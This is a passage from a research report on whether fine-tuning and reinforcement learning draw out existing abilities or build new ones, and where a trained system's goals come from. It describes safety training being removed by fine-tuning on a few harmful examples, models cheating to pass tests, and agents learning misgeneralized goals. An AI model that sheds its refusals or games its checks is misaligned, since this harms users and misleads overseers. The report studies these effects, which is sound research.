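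One reason for the rise is that a new skill may have many parts. If it has 50 and each example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to cover them all. Until then, each further example can be more valuable than the last because it helps complete a skill the model can use. Learning the answer format can hide this rise by improving scores rapidly at the start, so the team recommends scoring only the answer itself.

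In their most convincing test, they first taught models a related skill, such as multiplication. A task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is the result we would expect if the measure tracks missing abilities. The results come from arithmetic and reasoning tasks, with models of up to 14 billion weights, so they support the measure more than they support the chess claim.

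EDL also has limits as a test for elicitation. It depends on the training algorithm, and it measures how much prediction improves but not how the model predicts. Learning a new rule can take few bits if the rule is simple. For example, a cipher that shifts every letter by the same amount has only 25 possible settings, so choosing one takes fewer than five bits. Combining two existing skills might take just as few, so a low EDL can't distinguish elicitation from composition.

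Donoway and colleagues also found that LoRA starts to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained weight for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. If the adapter's limited capacity were the only cause, the threshold should be the same in both cases. They acknowledge that the theory behind these thresholds is an open question.

### What the chess models learned

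Other chess experiments make it plausible that fine-tuning constructs new abilities, or at least involves a great deal of learning. Fauber (2024), in *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, fine-tuned language models with only 28 million and 125 million weights on between 1,000 and a million examples. The models learned to propose legal moves and solve chess problems, and they made fewer false moves when trained on more examples. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) starts from the premise that language models lack the basic ability that reward-based training would need to build on. It therefore turns the output of specialized chess systems into training examples that include the reasoning as well as the move. A model with four billion weights scored 48.1% on puzzles, ahead of all the open models in the comparison and most of the commercial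 ones. The chess knowledge came from outside the model, so elicitation alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

But a model can learn to solve chess puzzles without a general language model's knowledge. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) presents KinGPT, a model with 25 million weights that can only solve chess puzzles. It beat recent chess-trained language models on a large sample of beginner puzzles, but apparently by matching patterns, so its skill may be narrow. It is also hard to rule out that the pretrained models already had useful precursors of this skill, since web text contains many chess games, and predicting their moves well requires some grasp of the rules.

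### Unfamiliar ciphers

Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025) got a less favourable result for fine-tuning. They prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to solve mathematics problems while writing their reasoning in one of 28 ciphers. Even the strongest models did badly with little-known ciphers, although they could reason in rot13, a common cipher that moves each letter 13 places and turns "hello" into "uryyb". Models did better with ciphers that are more common in pretraining data, and they improved only slowly with more fine-tuning examples. *Rashid* (2026) notes that giving models the rules of simple shift ciphers did not make them reason in those ciphers consistently.

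Marks and colleagues count this as support for the view that post-training mostly elicits capabilities a model already has. The details suggest more specifically that the models struggled to combine two skills. They had learned the cipher well enough to often translate the ciphered text into English accurately, and they could solve the problems in English, but they failed at doing both together. Ciphered words also break up into unusual tokens, so the models have to reason with symbols for which pretraining formed few useful representations. The models did improve, though slowly, so a much larger set of examples might succeed.

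A similar gap appears without any fine-tuning. In *EsoLang-Bench*, leading models that scored 85–95% on standard programming tests scored 0–11% in obscure languages. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not significantly improve their scores. Programming skill learned in familiar languages evidently did not transfer easily to the obscure ones, although prompting alone can't show what training on those languages would have achieved.

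### How long the changes last

If fine-tuning leaves most of the original model intact, further training might undo its effects. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples made the model comply with nearly any such request. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened its refusals, though less. The wrappers that Jain and colleagues found could explain these results. Jain and colleagues also warned that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety training when adapting it to an apparently unrelated task.

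A model that loses a trained behaviour such as refusal may be damaged rather than returning to its earlier behaviour. Ji and colleagues looked for such a return in 2024 and reported what they called elasticity. Under further fine-tuning, the behaviour added by post-training declined quickly until the model was close to its pretraining behaviour, then much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. Their theoretical argument treats a model as a compressed version of its training data, which implies that new training disturbs what the model learned from a small dataset far more than what it learned from a large one.

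Models soon lost what they had learned from early training on brackets or cellular automata, so learning a behaviour first does not by itself make it last. If persistence depends on the amount of training, heavier post-training should leave more lasting changes than the brief fine-tuning in most of these experiments. Marks and colleagues also expect models to become less like their base versions as developers scale up post-training, and think it likely that enough post-training can teach new capabilities from scratch.

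## Can reinforcement learning give a pretrained model new abilities?

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to check answers, while fine-tuning on examples requires someone to supply them. A model trained with reinforcement learning could therefore, in principle, find solutions that nobody has shown it. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one or run the code on test cases. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

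In a common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several solutions to each problem, often eight. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The algorithm compares each solution's reward with the group's average, then makes the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely. If one solution in eight is correct, the algorithm pushes it up about seven times as strongly as it pushes each wrong one down. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

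### One attempt or many

A model's score after this training depends on how many attempts the test allows. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and a model's score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. In practice researchers don't know p. They draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked from the n would include a correct one:

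$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The trained model scores more than twenty times as high as the base model with one attempt, but with 256 attempts it solves only half of the problems that the base model almost always solves. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k for a large k comes closer to measuring what a model can solve within a given number of attempts.

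### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. They also tested models trained to write programs and to answer questions about images. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

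The team also trained a 7-billion-weight model and tested it along the way on competition problems held out from training:

| GRPO training steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reliability improved mostly early in training, while coverage fell mostly later. Given many attempts, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the team checked this on only two problems.

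Yue and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning ability after this training comes from the base model and stays within its limits. But when they compared six training algorithms on the same held-out problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model. The training therefore often narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but not always.

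By contrast, distillation, which is fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, increased the number of problems a model could solve. A model trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts (k). *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more closely, using the same base model and dataset for both. Reinforcement learning caused a net loss of solvable problems on four of six benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning caused no net loss on any. On the Minerva benchmark, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 41% with one attempt, compared with 36% for the fine-tuned model, but 55% with 256 attempts, compared with 67%.

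Reinforcement learning can build skills from scratch in other settings, as it did when AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random weights. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has far more possible choices than a Go player, so a model starting from random weights would almost never write anything worth rewarding. Pretraining solves this problem by making sensible attempts likely, but it also keeps them close to what the model already does.

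### Few tokens change

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) generated solutions with a base model, then checked which token the trained model ranked highest at each position. Across four pairs of models, the models' choices differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. Where they differed, the trained model's choice was usually the base model's second or third most likely token, and it fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions. Most differences occurred where the base model was already uncertain about the next token.

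In the next test, the base model wrote the solutions, but the researchers replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. Its accuracy then matched the trained model's exactly. This was almost guaranteed, because both models always picked their most likely token, so the corrected text was practically what the trained model would have written. Random replacements did not help, which is more informative because it shows that the improvement depended on the trained model's particular choices and not just on changing the base model's text.

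The team's cheap substitute for reinforcement learning provides better evidence for elicitation. The base model attempted 50 problems 20 times each, and a small adapter learned to favour choices that had led to right answers over those that had led to wrong ones, training only at points where the base model had been unsure. For about $5, this raised a 7-billion-weight model's average on six mathematics tests from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two models that other groups had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300. All the training material came from the base model's attempts at problems it sometimes solved, so most of the improvement was probably elicitation.

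The small number of changed tokens is weaker evidence. Suppose training changes 2% of the tokens in a 1,000-token solution, or 20 tokens. If the base model gives each new token a probability of 20%, and the solution needs all of them, the base model would write the whole solution about once in 10¹⁴ attempts, even though each token is plausible on its own. Real problems usually have many routes to the answer, so the true odds are rarely this bad. But a trained model can differ from its base in only a few tokens, all plausible under the base model, and still do something the base model would never do in practice.

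### What reweighting allows

The reweighting formula introduced earlier helps to show which gains need nothing new. To derive it, write $\pi_{\text{base}}$ for the base model's probabilities (earlier $p_0$), r for the reward and β, as before, for the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the probabilities π that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)}$$

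The first sum is the average reward, and the second measures how far the model has moved from the base model. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from any answer to any other brings no gain, which means that the benefit of a little more probability is the same for every answer:

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)} + 1\right] = c$$

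Here c is the same for all answers to the prompt. Solving for π gives the earlier formula:

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal solution leaves zero probabilities at zero and preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers with equal rewards, so it never abandons one correct method for another. With rewards of 1 and 0, it multiplies the odds of solving a problem by $e^{1/\beta}$, whatever they were before. An exact optimum would therefore never lower pass@k on any problem. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured must come from differences between real training and this ideal. For example, their training runs left out the penalty, although adding a small one made pass@128 worse.

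Very rare answers can still become common. Li and Liu compare two answers, a and b, by taking the logarithm of their ratio:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi(b|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b|x)} + \frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

Let β be the weight on the penalty for departing from the base model. At the optimum, a rare answer is more likely than a common one if its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the log of the ratio of the common answer's probability to the rare one's in the base model. Suppose the right answer has a probability of one in a million in the base model and earns a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0. Its probability at the optimum is 2% if β is 0.1, 21% if β is 0.08 and 95% if β is 0.06. A modest change in β can therefore make it look as if the model has suddenly gained a new ability.

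The formula describes where training would end up, but the model may be unable to get there because it succeeds too rarely. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts and makes eight attempts per round, only about one round in 125,000 will include a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such problems need some outside structure, such as a planned sequence of problems, before reward can help.

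Easier problems can provide that structure because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right a quarter of the time. It completes all ten about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems makes each step 90% reliable, the model completes the long solution 35% of the time. The formula leaves out this transfer between problems because it treats every prompt separately.

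Li and Liu use the term "barrier" for cases where success depends on getting through a series of unlikely intermediate states, and they expect that crossing one usually takes search, tools or rewards for partial progress. The ten-step solution comes close to this case. Each step is common, but the whole solution is out of reach for any ordinary sampling budget. If reward training makes it reliable, Li and Liu would count that as creation and not just reweighting. In this report's terms it is composition, because the model could already produce each step.

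### Why coverage shrinks

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the falling pass@256 to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the model's success rate is probably near 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. Further training on the problem can't raise its pass@256 and can only concentrate the model on the solutions it already favours.

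Researchers trained a 7-billion-weight model with 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they instead trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Wrong answers earned a reward of −1 in this set-up, so the model could learn what to avoid even when every attempt in a group failed.

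Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems through ordinary training. The model became able to solve some problems early on that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The average can therefore fall even when the model makes real gains on particular problems.

### Does longer training help?

In 2025 a team at NVIDIA argued that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it continues long enough. Their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), uses several measures to keep the model exploring, including periodically replacing the reference model in the penalty with the current model. By the formula, each replacement lets the same factor apply again. With β at 0.1, a one-in-a-million answer would reach 2% after one round and 99.8% after two, if each round reached its optimum. With these replacements,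 the penalty slows the model's departure from its starting point but doesn't permanently limit it.

Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, tested the resulting models with between about a thousand and 16,384 attempts per problem. The starting model had 1.5 billion weights and was distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Of 3,404 problems, it and the later ProRL model both solved 2,388. ProRL alone solved 48, the starting model alone solved 175, and neither solved 793. Sampling luck would give each model about as many problems that it alone solved, so it can't explain the gap between 48 and 175.

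The results differed between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of the problems with one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. An earlier ProRL model kept its lead on three other kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts tested. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, although mathematics tests made up nearly half of the problems.

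Longer training therefore seems to enable a model to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve others. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly reports that with ProRL, abilities expanded on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks and plateaued on others. It attributes many of the conflicting findings in this area to differences in how well the base model already suited the task.

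### New procedures from known parts

Nobody can search all of a commercial base model's pretraining data, so it is hard to show that any skill the model gains later had no precedent there. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small transformer from scratch on data they generated themselves.

The data came from a grammar of 20 letters in which each letter can turn into certain strings. In one version, *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd* and *s* can become *iq*. An expansion applies a rule forwards, and a contraction applies it backwards. The model was pretrained on random chains of single steps. In the later task, it received a string and had to reduce it to one target letter. For *ndiq*, it could write *qiq*, then *qs*, then *a*. It earned a reward if the steps were in the right format and the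 last letter was correct, even if the steps in between broke the rules.

The model could write at most 256 tokens, and the researchers defined a problem as hard if its solution, written one contraction at a time, was too long to fit. Solving a hard problem therefore required shortcuts. One legitimate shortcut, called a macro, merges successive contractions into one step, such as going from *qiq* straight to *a*. Another performs independent contractions in the same step, such as going from *ndiq* to *qs*. The model could also cheat by writing an invalid step.

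The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at single contractions. Macros started to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became more common later. The model also reused macros it had already found to solve new problems, so it didn't need a new lucky guess each time.

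Imitating successful attempts did not work as well. The team trained another copy of the model to reproduce its own successful solutions, a method called rejection fine-tuning. It improved faster at first, then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. The difference comes from the failed attempts. In a group of G attempts with n successes, suppose a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures. GRPO makes that step more likely or less likely according to the sign of

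$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures, the result is −1/2, and GRPO discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and copies the whole success, including the invalid step. Akgül and colleagues saw a similar effect in their low-compute method. With a 1.5-billion-weight model, learning from correct attempts alone raised accuracy on one mathematics test from 29.8% to 39.8%, while learning from both correct and wrong attempts raised it to 50.2%.

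### What pretraining had to organize

Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions over expansions. When the preference was weak, reinforcement learning never reliably produced macros or parallel contractions. Both appeared earlier and more often as the preference got stronger.

A stronger preference makes contractions more common overall and also makes them follow one another more often. To separate these effects, the team generated data with about as many contractions as in one of the successful versions, but with fewer in a row. Reinforcement learning on a model trained on this data mostly failed to produce the shortcuts. The model needed experience with runs of contractions as well as frequent practice with each rule, probably because a macro compresses a run, and a model that rarely produces runs has little to compress. This resembles the earlier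 experiment with invented biographies, where reward training could combine two skills only if the model had both, but here the arrangement of the skills mattered as well.

The researchers then tried a similar task with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with four billion weights. The model had to simplify logical circuits by removing gates, using at most 128 tokens. They represented the gates with unfamiliar symbols and first fine-tuned the model on examples that removed one gate at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 in four groups of increasing length, using only 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used at least one valid macro.

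The new procedures worked beyond the exact strings that had earned rewards. The model learned to replace X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) with X, where ⊕ means "one or the other but not both", and did so correctly in all 20 test circuits where this applied, with different variables each time. It also simplified X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y), where ∨ means "or", in seven of nine cases, although training had never required this. It did not replace (X ∧ Y) ∨ X with X, a shortcut with a different structure, in any of 11 opportunities (∧ means "and").

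Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that the base model provides ingredients and reinforcement learning builds procedures from them. The small transformer experiment is good evidence of composition, since the training data are known and contained no macros. The evidence from Qwen3-4B is less clear, because its pretraining data probably covered Boolean logic, and the fine-tuning had just taught it to write out every step, which would make shortcuts rare even if it could already take them. In both experiments, the hard problems were hard only because of the token limit. With a higher limit, the starting models could probably have solved many of them one step at a time.

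### How far can pass@k settle the question?

Correct answers found over many attempts may be lucky guesses, which is one reason for caution. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a yes-or-no question, ten guesses are almost always enough. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems their base model had solved. They found at least one correct solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems in a school mathematics set and for five of six in AIME. The same crossover also appeared in programming tasks, where guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests.

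But a different measure of success can reverse this result. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight Qwen model called DAPO beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. When Yue and colleagues tested the same two models on AIME 2024 and checked only the final answers, the base model overtook the trained one given enough attempts. Some of the base model's apparent coverage may therefore be right answers reached through bad reasoning, though the hand checks suggest that not all of it is.

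Finite sampling is a separate problem, because a model that fails 1,024 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a test with 256 attempts would find a success only slightly more than half the time, so two such tests of an unchanged model would disagree about half the time on whether it can solve the problem. This could account for some of the problems that Chen and colleagues counted as newly solvable. Luck cannot explain Qwen3-4B's gains on the circuits, because a success rate of 0.3% would produce a success in 16 attempts less than 5% of the time. Training may still have amplified complete solutions that the model could already produce, though very rarely.

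The choice of benchmark also affects the answer. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, the base model already solved 96.2% of one popular mathematics test with 256 attempts, so even a large expansion of its abilities could barely have raised the score. Most of these studies used mathematics, on which the Qwen models had been heavily trained before reinforcement learning. Tasks that pretraining covered thinly leave more room for new abilities, but if the model also lacks the component skills, reinforcement learning has nothing to combine. The most informative tests would probably use tasks for which the base model has the component skills but almost never combines them.

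## Where could a trained system's goals come from?

A language model that solves more problems after reward training has become better at reaching certain outcomes, but its scores don't show which outcomes its behaviour would tend towards in other situations. A model rewarded for code that passes a set of tests could end up reliably writing correct code, or reliably making tests pass, even by cheating. If the tests catch every error and every trick, a model with either goal earns the same reward.

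There are at least four accounts of how a system acquires one goal instead of another, and they differ mainly in what they assume was already in the system before reward training began.

### Reward and random weights

The simplest account is that reward alone can create goals. Marks and colleagues cite networks that Silver and others trained in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go. The networks started from random weights and reached a superhuman level without any human games to learn from. After training, they tended to play towards a win from almost any position. The random weights contained no goal and the training included no human games, so reward must have produced this tendency.

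One objection is that the designers supplied part of the goal themselves. The network learned to estimate the chances of winning, but people wrote the search program that looked several moves ahead and favoured moves with good estimates. This objection doesn't apply to the simpler game-playing agents that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained with rewards in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Those networks computed each move directly from the pixels on the screen, with no built-in search, and still learned to cross levels they had never seen.

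In CoinRun, a simple video game, the character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was the only reward and was always at the right-hand end. When researchers then put the coin in random places, the trained agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

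The reward could not have prevented this, because "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same reward in every training level. As in the three-bit problem, several rules fitted the data, and the learner's biases determined which one it learned.

A score alone can make the failure look like partial success. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin still ran into it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent's skill at staying alive could explain the difference.

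Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has just stopped working. It compares two explanations of the agent's path τ:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first formula averages the probability of the path over the possible reward functions R that an agent could be pursuing. The second averages it over fixed rules d that choose moves without pursuing a goal. In both, η is the prior probability of each possibility. If the agent explanation fits better but the agent earns little reward, its goal has misgeneralized. In a small grid world, a path that led reliably to the old location of the goal had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems,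 and its result depends on the choice of η.

### Which goal does a learner pick up?

Other tests by Langosco and colleagues suggest which goals a network favours. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the network, the training method or the way the objects appeared on the screen.

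In another maze, the agent collected keys and earned a reward each time it used one to open a chest. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it had. Collecting keys had been a necessary step towards the reward and happened more often than the reward itself, which may have made it easier to learn.

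The CoinRun agent was trained with two components, which learned different wrong goals. The critic, which estimates how much reward is coming, learned to value the wall at the end of the level. It gave its highest values to positions next to that wall, whether or not a coin was there. The actor, which chooses moves, learned to move right. When given a wall it could pass through, it kept going right in all 114 cases.

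Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go after it. A rough estimate from the 55.5% baseline is that an agent that ignored the coin would lose less than 1% of the available reward in such training, so even a small difference in reward can determine which goal an agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to seek them everywhere. But in a maze where the agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese near the top right corner, it kept heading for the corner until the cheese's possible locations covered quite a large area. Designers also have to know what to vary. In hindsight, the coin's fixed position obviously mattered, but a complex task has many regularities like it.

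### Innate rewards and learned concepts

Byrnes starts his account of motivation by dividing the brain into a Learning Subsystem, the parts he thinks learn from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, the brainstem and hypothalamus. The Steering Subsystem produces rewards and other signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

Some of these circuits influence behaviour without any learned concepts. Byrnes cites one in the rat hypothalamus that raises the appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous shortages. Most human goals are harder to explain this way. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of shame at making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The feeling seems to depend on an innate signal, but the brainstem has no representation of "scientist" or "admire".

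Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors make the connection. Each one receives activity from the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict a particular steering signal. In a simple version, let $c_i$ be 1 when concept i is active and 0 otherwise, and let s be the innate signal. The assessor's prediction v and its learning rule could be

$$v = \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\,(s - v)\,c_i$$

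where η is now the size of a learning step. Only the concepts that are active at the time change their weights, and they stop changing when the prediction is right. If a child only ever eats cake at parties, and sweetness produces a signal of 1, then "cake" and "party" each end up with a weight of 0.5. Eating cake at home and attending parties without cake would move the weights towards 1 and 0. Until then, the child has the same problem as the CoinRun agent, since two concepts predict the reward equally well.

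Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. An innate circuit may trigger laughter when there are mild signs of danger but no serious threat, as in tickling or peekaboo. Researchers have found circuits of this kind in tickled rats. As a child forms more abstract concepts of threat and safety, an assessor can learn to predict laughter from these concepts, and eventually a joke can make the child laugh as tickling does. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, one of which predicts how rewarding a thought is overall.

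Several findings fit this picture. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect evolution to have put most of its detailed instructions. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so a brain can use many training signals at once. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the memory of a tutor's song, so a reward can depend on something the bird has learned. None of these findings is direct evidence for Thought Assessors. The *Asterisk* essay is sympathetic to the theory but describes it as far from validated in its details, and predicts that testing it would require very large brain-mapping projects.

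### Can a genome refer to a concept?

Byrnes needs the assessors because, he argues, the genome can't attach a reward directly to a learned concept. Turner makes the same argument in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, using the fear of death as an example. The genome can't specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death, because the concept has no predictable location in the brain. Similarly, before training a network, a programmer can't write code to read off how many trees the network represents in a scene, because nobody knows how it will encode trees.

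The argument is only about what the genome specifies directly. The genome still shapes the whole adult brain indirectly, just as a programmer shapes a network by choosing its data and training method. Evidence from twins that biases and values are partly heritable does not refute the argument, because genes could affect values by changing the reward circuits. One reply to *The heritability of human values*, a critique based on such evidence, includes a guess that describing our innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

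A better objection is that the genome could find a learned concept without having its address. It could supply a crude detector for some examples of a thing, then strengthen connections from whichever neurons respond to the same examples. An innate face detector could find the learned concept of a person in this way. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman showed how such a process might work in a computational model. The model used a simple innate cue, one object setting another in motion, to label hands, and then used hands to help work out where people were looking. But Thought Assessors are a version of this idea, so the objection narrows the argument without defeating Byrnes's account. On this view, the genome can point to concepts that have recognizable examples, such as faces, but is much less able to point to "having many descendants".

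### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory in 2022. It deals less with innate circuits than Byrnes's work does and more with how each reward changes a learner. Pope's interview on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk, describes it as a perspective for finding what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

The theory begins with the observation that reward need not be something a learner aims at. In a training program, reward is a number that sets the size and direction of a change in the weights. Suppose a network scores each action by adding up the activity $h_i$ of its internal units, multiplied by weights $w_i$. When it takes action a in situation x, a standard algorithm changes the weights behind that action's score by

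$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\bigl(1-\pi(a|x)\bigr)\,h_i$$

where r is the reward, b is the reward expected on average, π(a|x) is the probability the network gave the action, and α is the step size. A unit that was inactive has $h_i = 0$, so its weight stays the same. A better-than-average reward therefore strengthens the contribution of whatever was active when the network acted, and the network doesn't have to represent the reward at all.

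Turner and Pope infer that values develop from the concepts a learner has when it is rewarded. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of someone who is rewarded by a friend's smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these rewards, the person has a lasting tendency, which the theory calls a shard, to seek the friend's company in similar situations. In a forum guide to the theory, Udell and Noosphere89 define shards as computations that steer behaviour and become active only in certain contexts. Behaviour depends on how a person's or network's many shards combine.

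The CoinRun agent fits this description fairly well, because its actor and critic were trained on the same rewards but respond to different things. So does the agent that mostly collected keys and sometimes opened chests. A chess program fits less well, because its play tends towards the same outcome in almost every position. Shard theory can describe it as having one dominant shard, but a theory that allows both many small tendencies and one large one predicts little until it specifies when each will occur.

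The idea that values grow from concepts already present has another problem, which is that the formula covers only the last layer of weights. Training also changes the earlier layers, and enough training can form new concepts, as it does in image networks that start from random weights. A defender could correctly reply that each new concept begins as a small change to something already active, but the more of these changes there are, the less we can infer about the final concepts from the starting ones.

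Long training could also favour a general tendency to work out what earns reward, because a computation that does this could be strengthened on every task, while one that helps only with juice is strengthened only when there is juice. Turner and Pope's argument shows that reward does not automatically become the goal, but it doesn't rule this out. The learner would need to represent how its behaviour is scored and act on that representation. A network trained from random weights to play CoinRun is unlikely to do this, but a language model may have processed a lot of text about reward and training before it receives its first reward.

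### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model applies specifically to language models. In their account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines the model's version of one character, which they call the Assistant. In their view, the Assistant's traits, including its goals, largely determine how the finished system behaves. They present the idea as a summary of earlier proposals by several others.

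In its strictest form, which they discuss separately, post-training works like Bayesian updating. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would write it:

$$P(\text{persona}|\text{examples}) \propto P(\text{persona}) \prod_i P(y_i|x_i, \text{persona})$$

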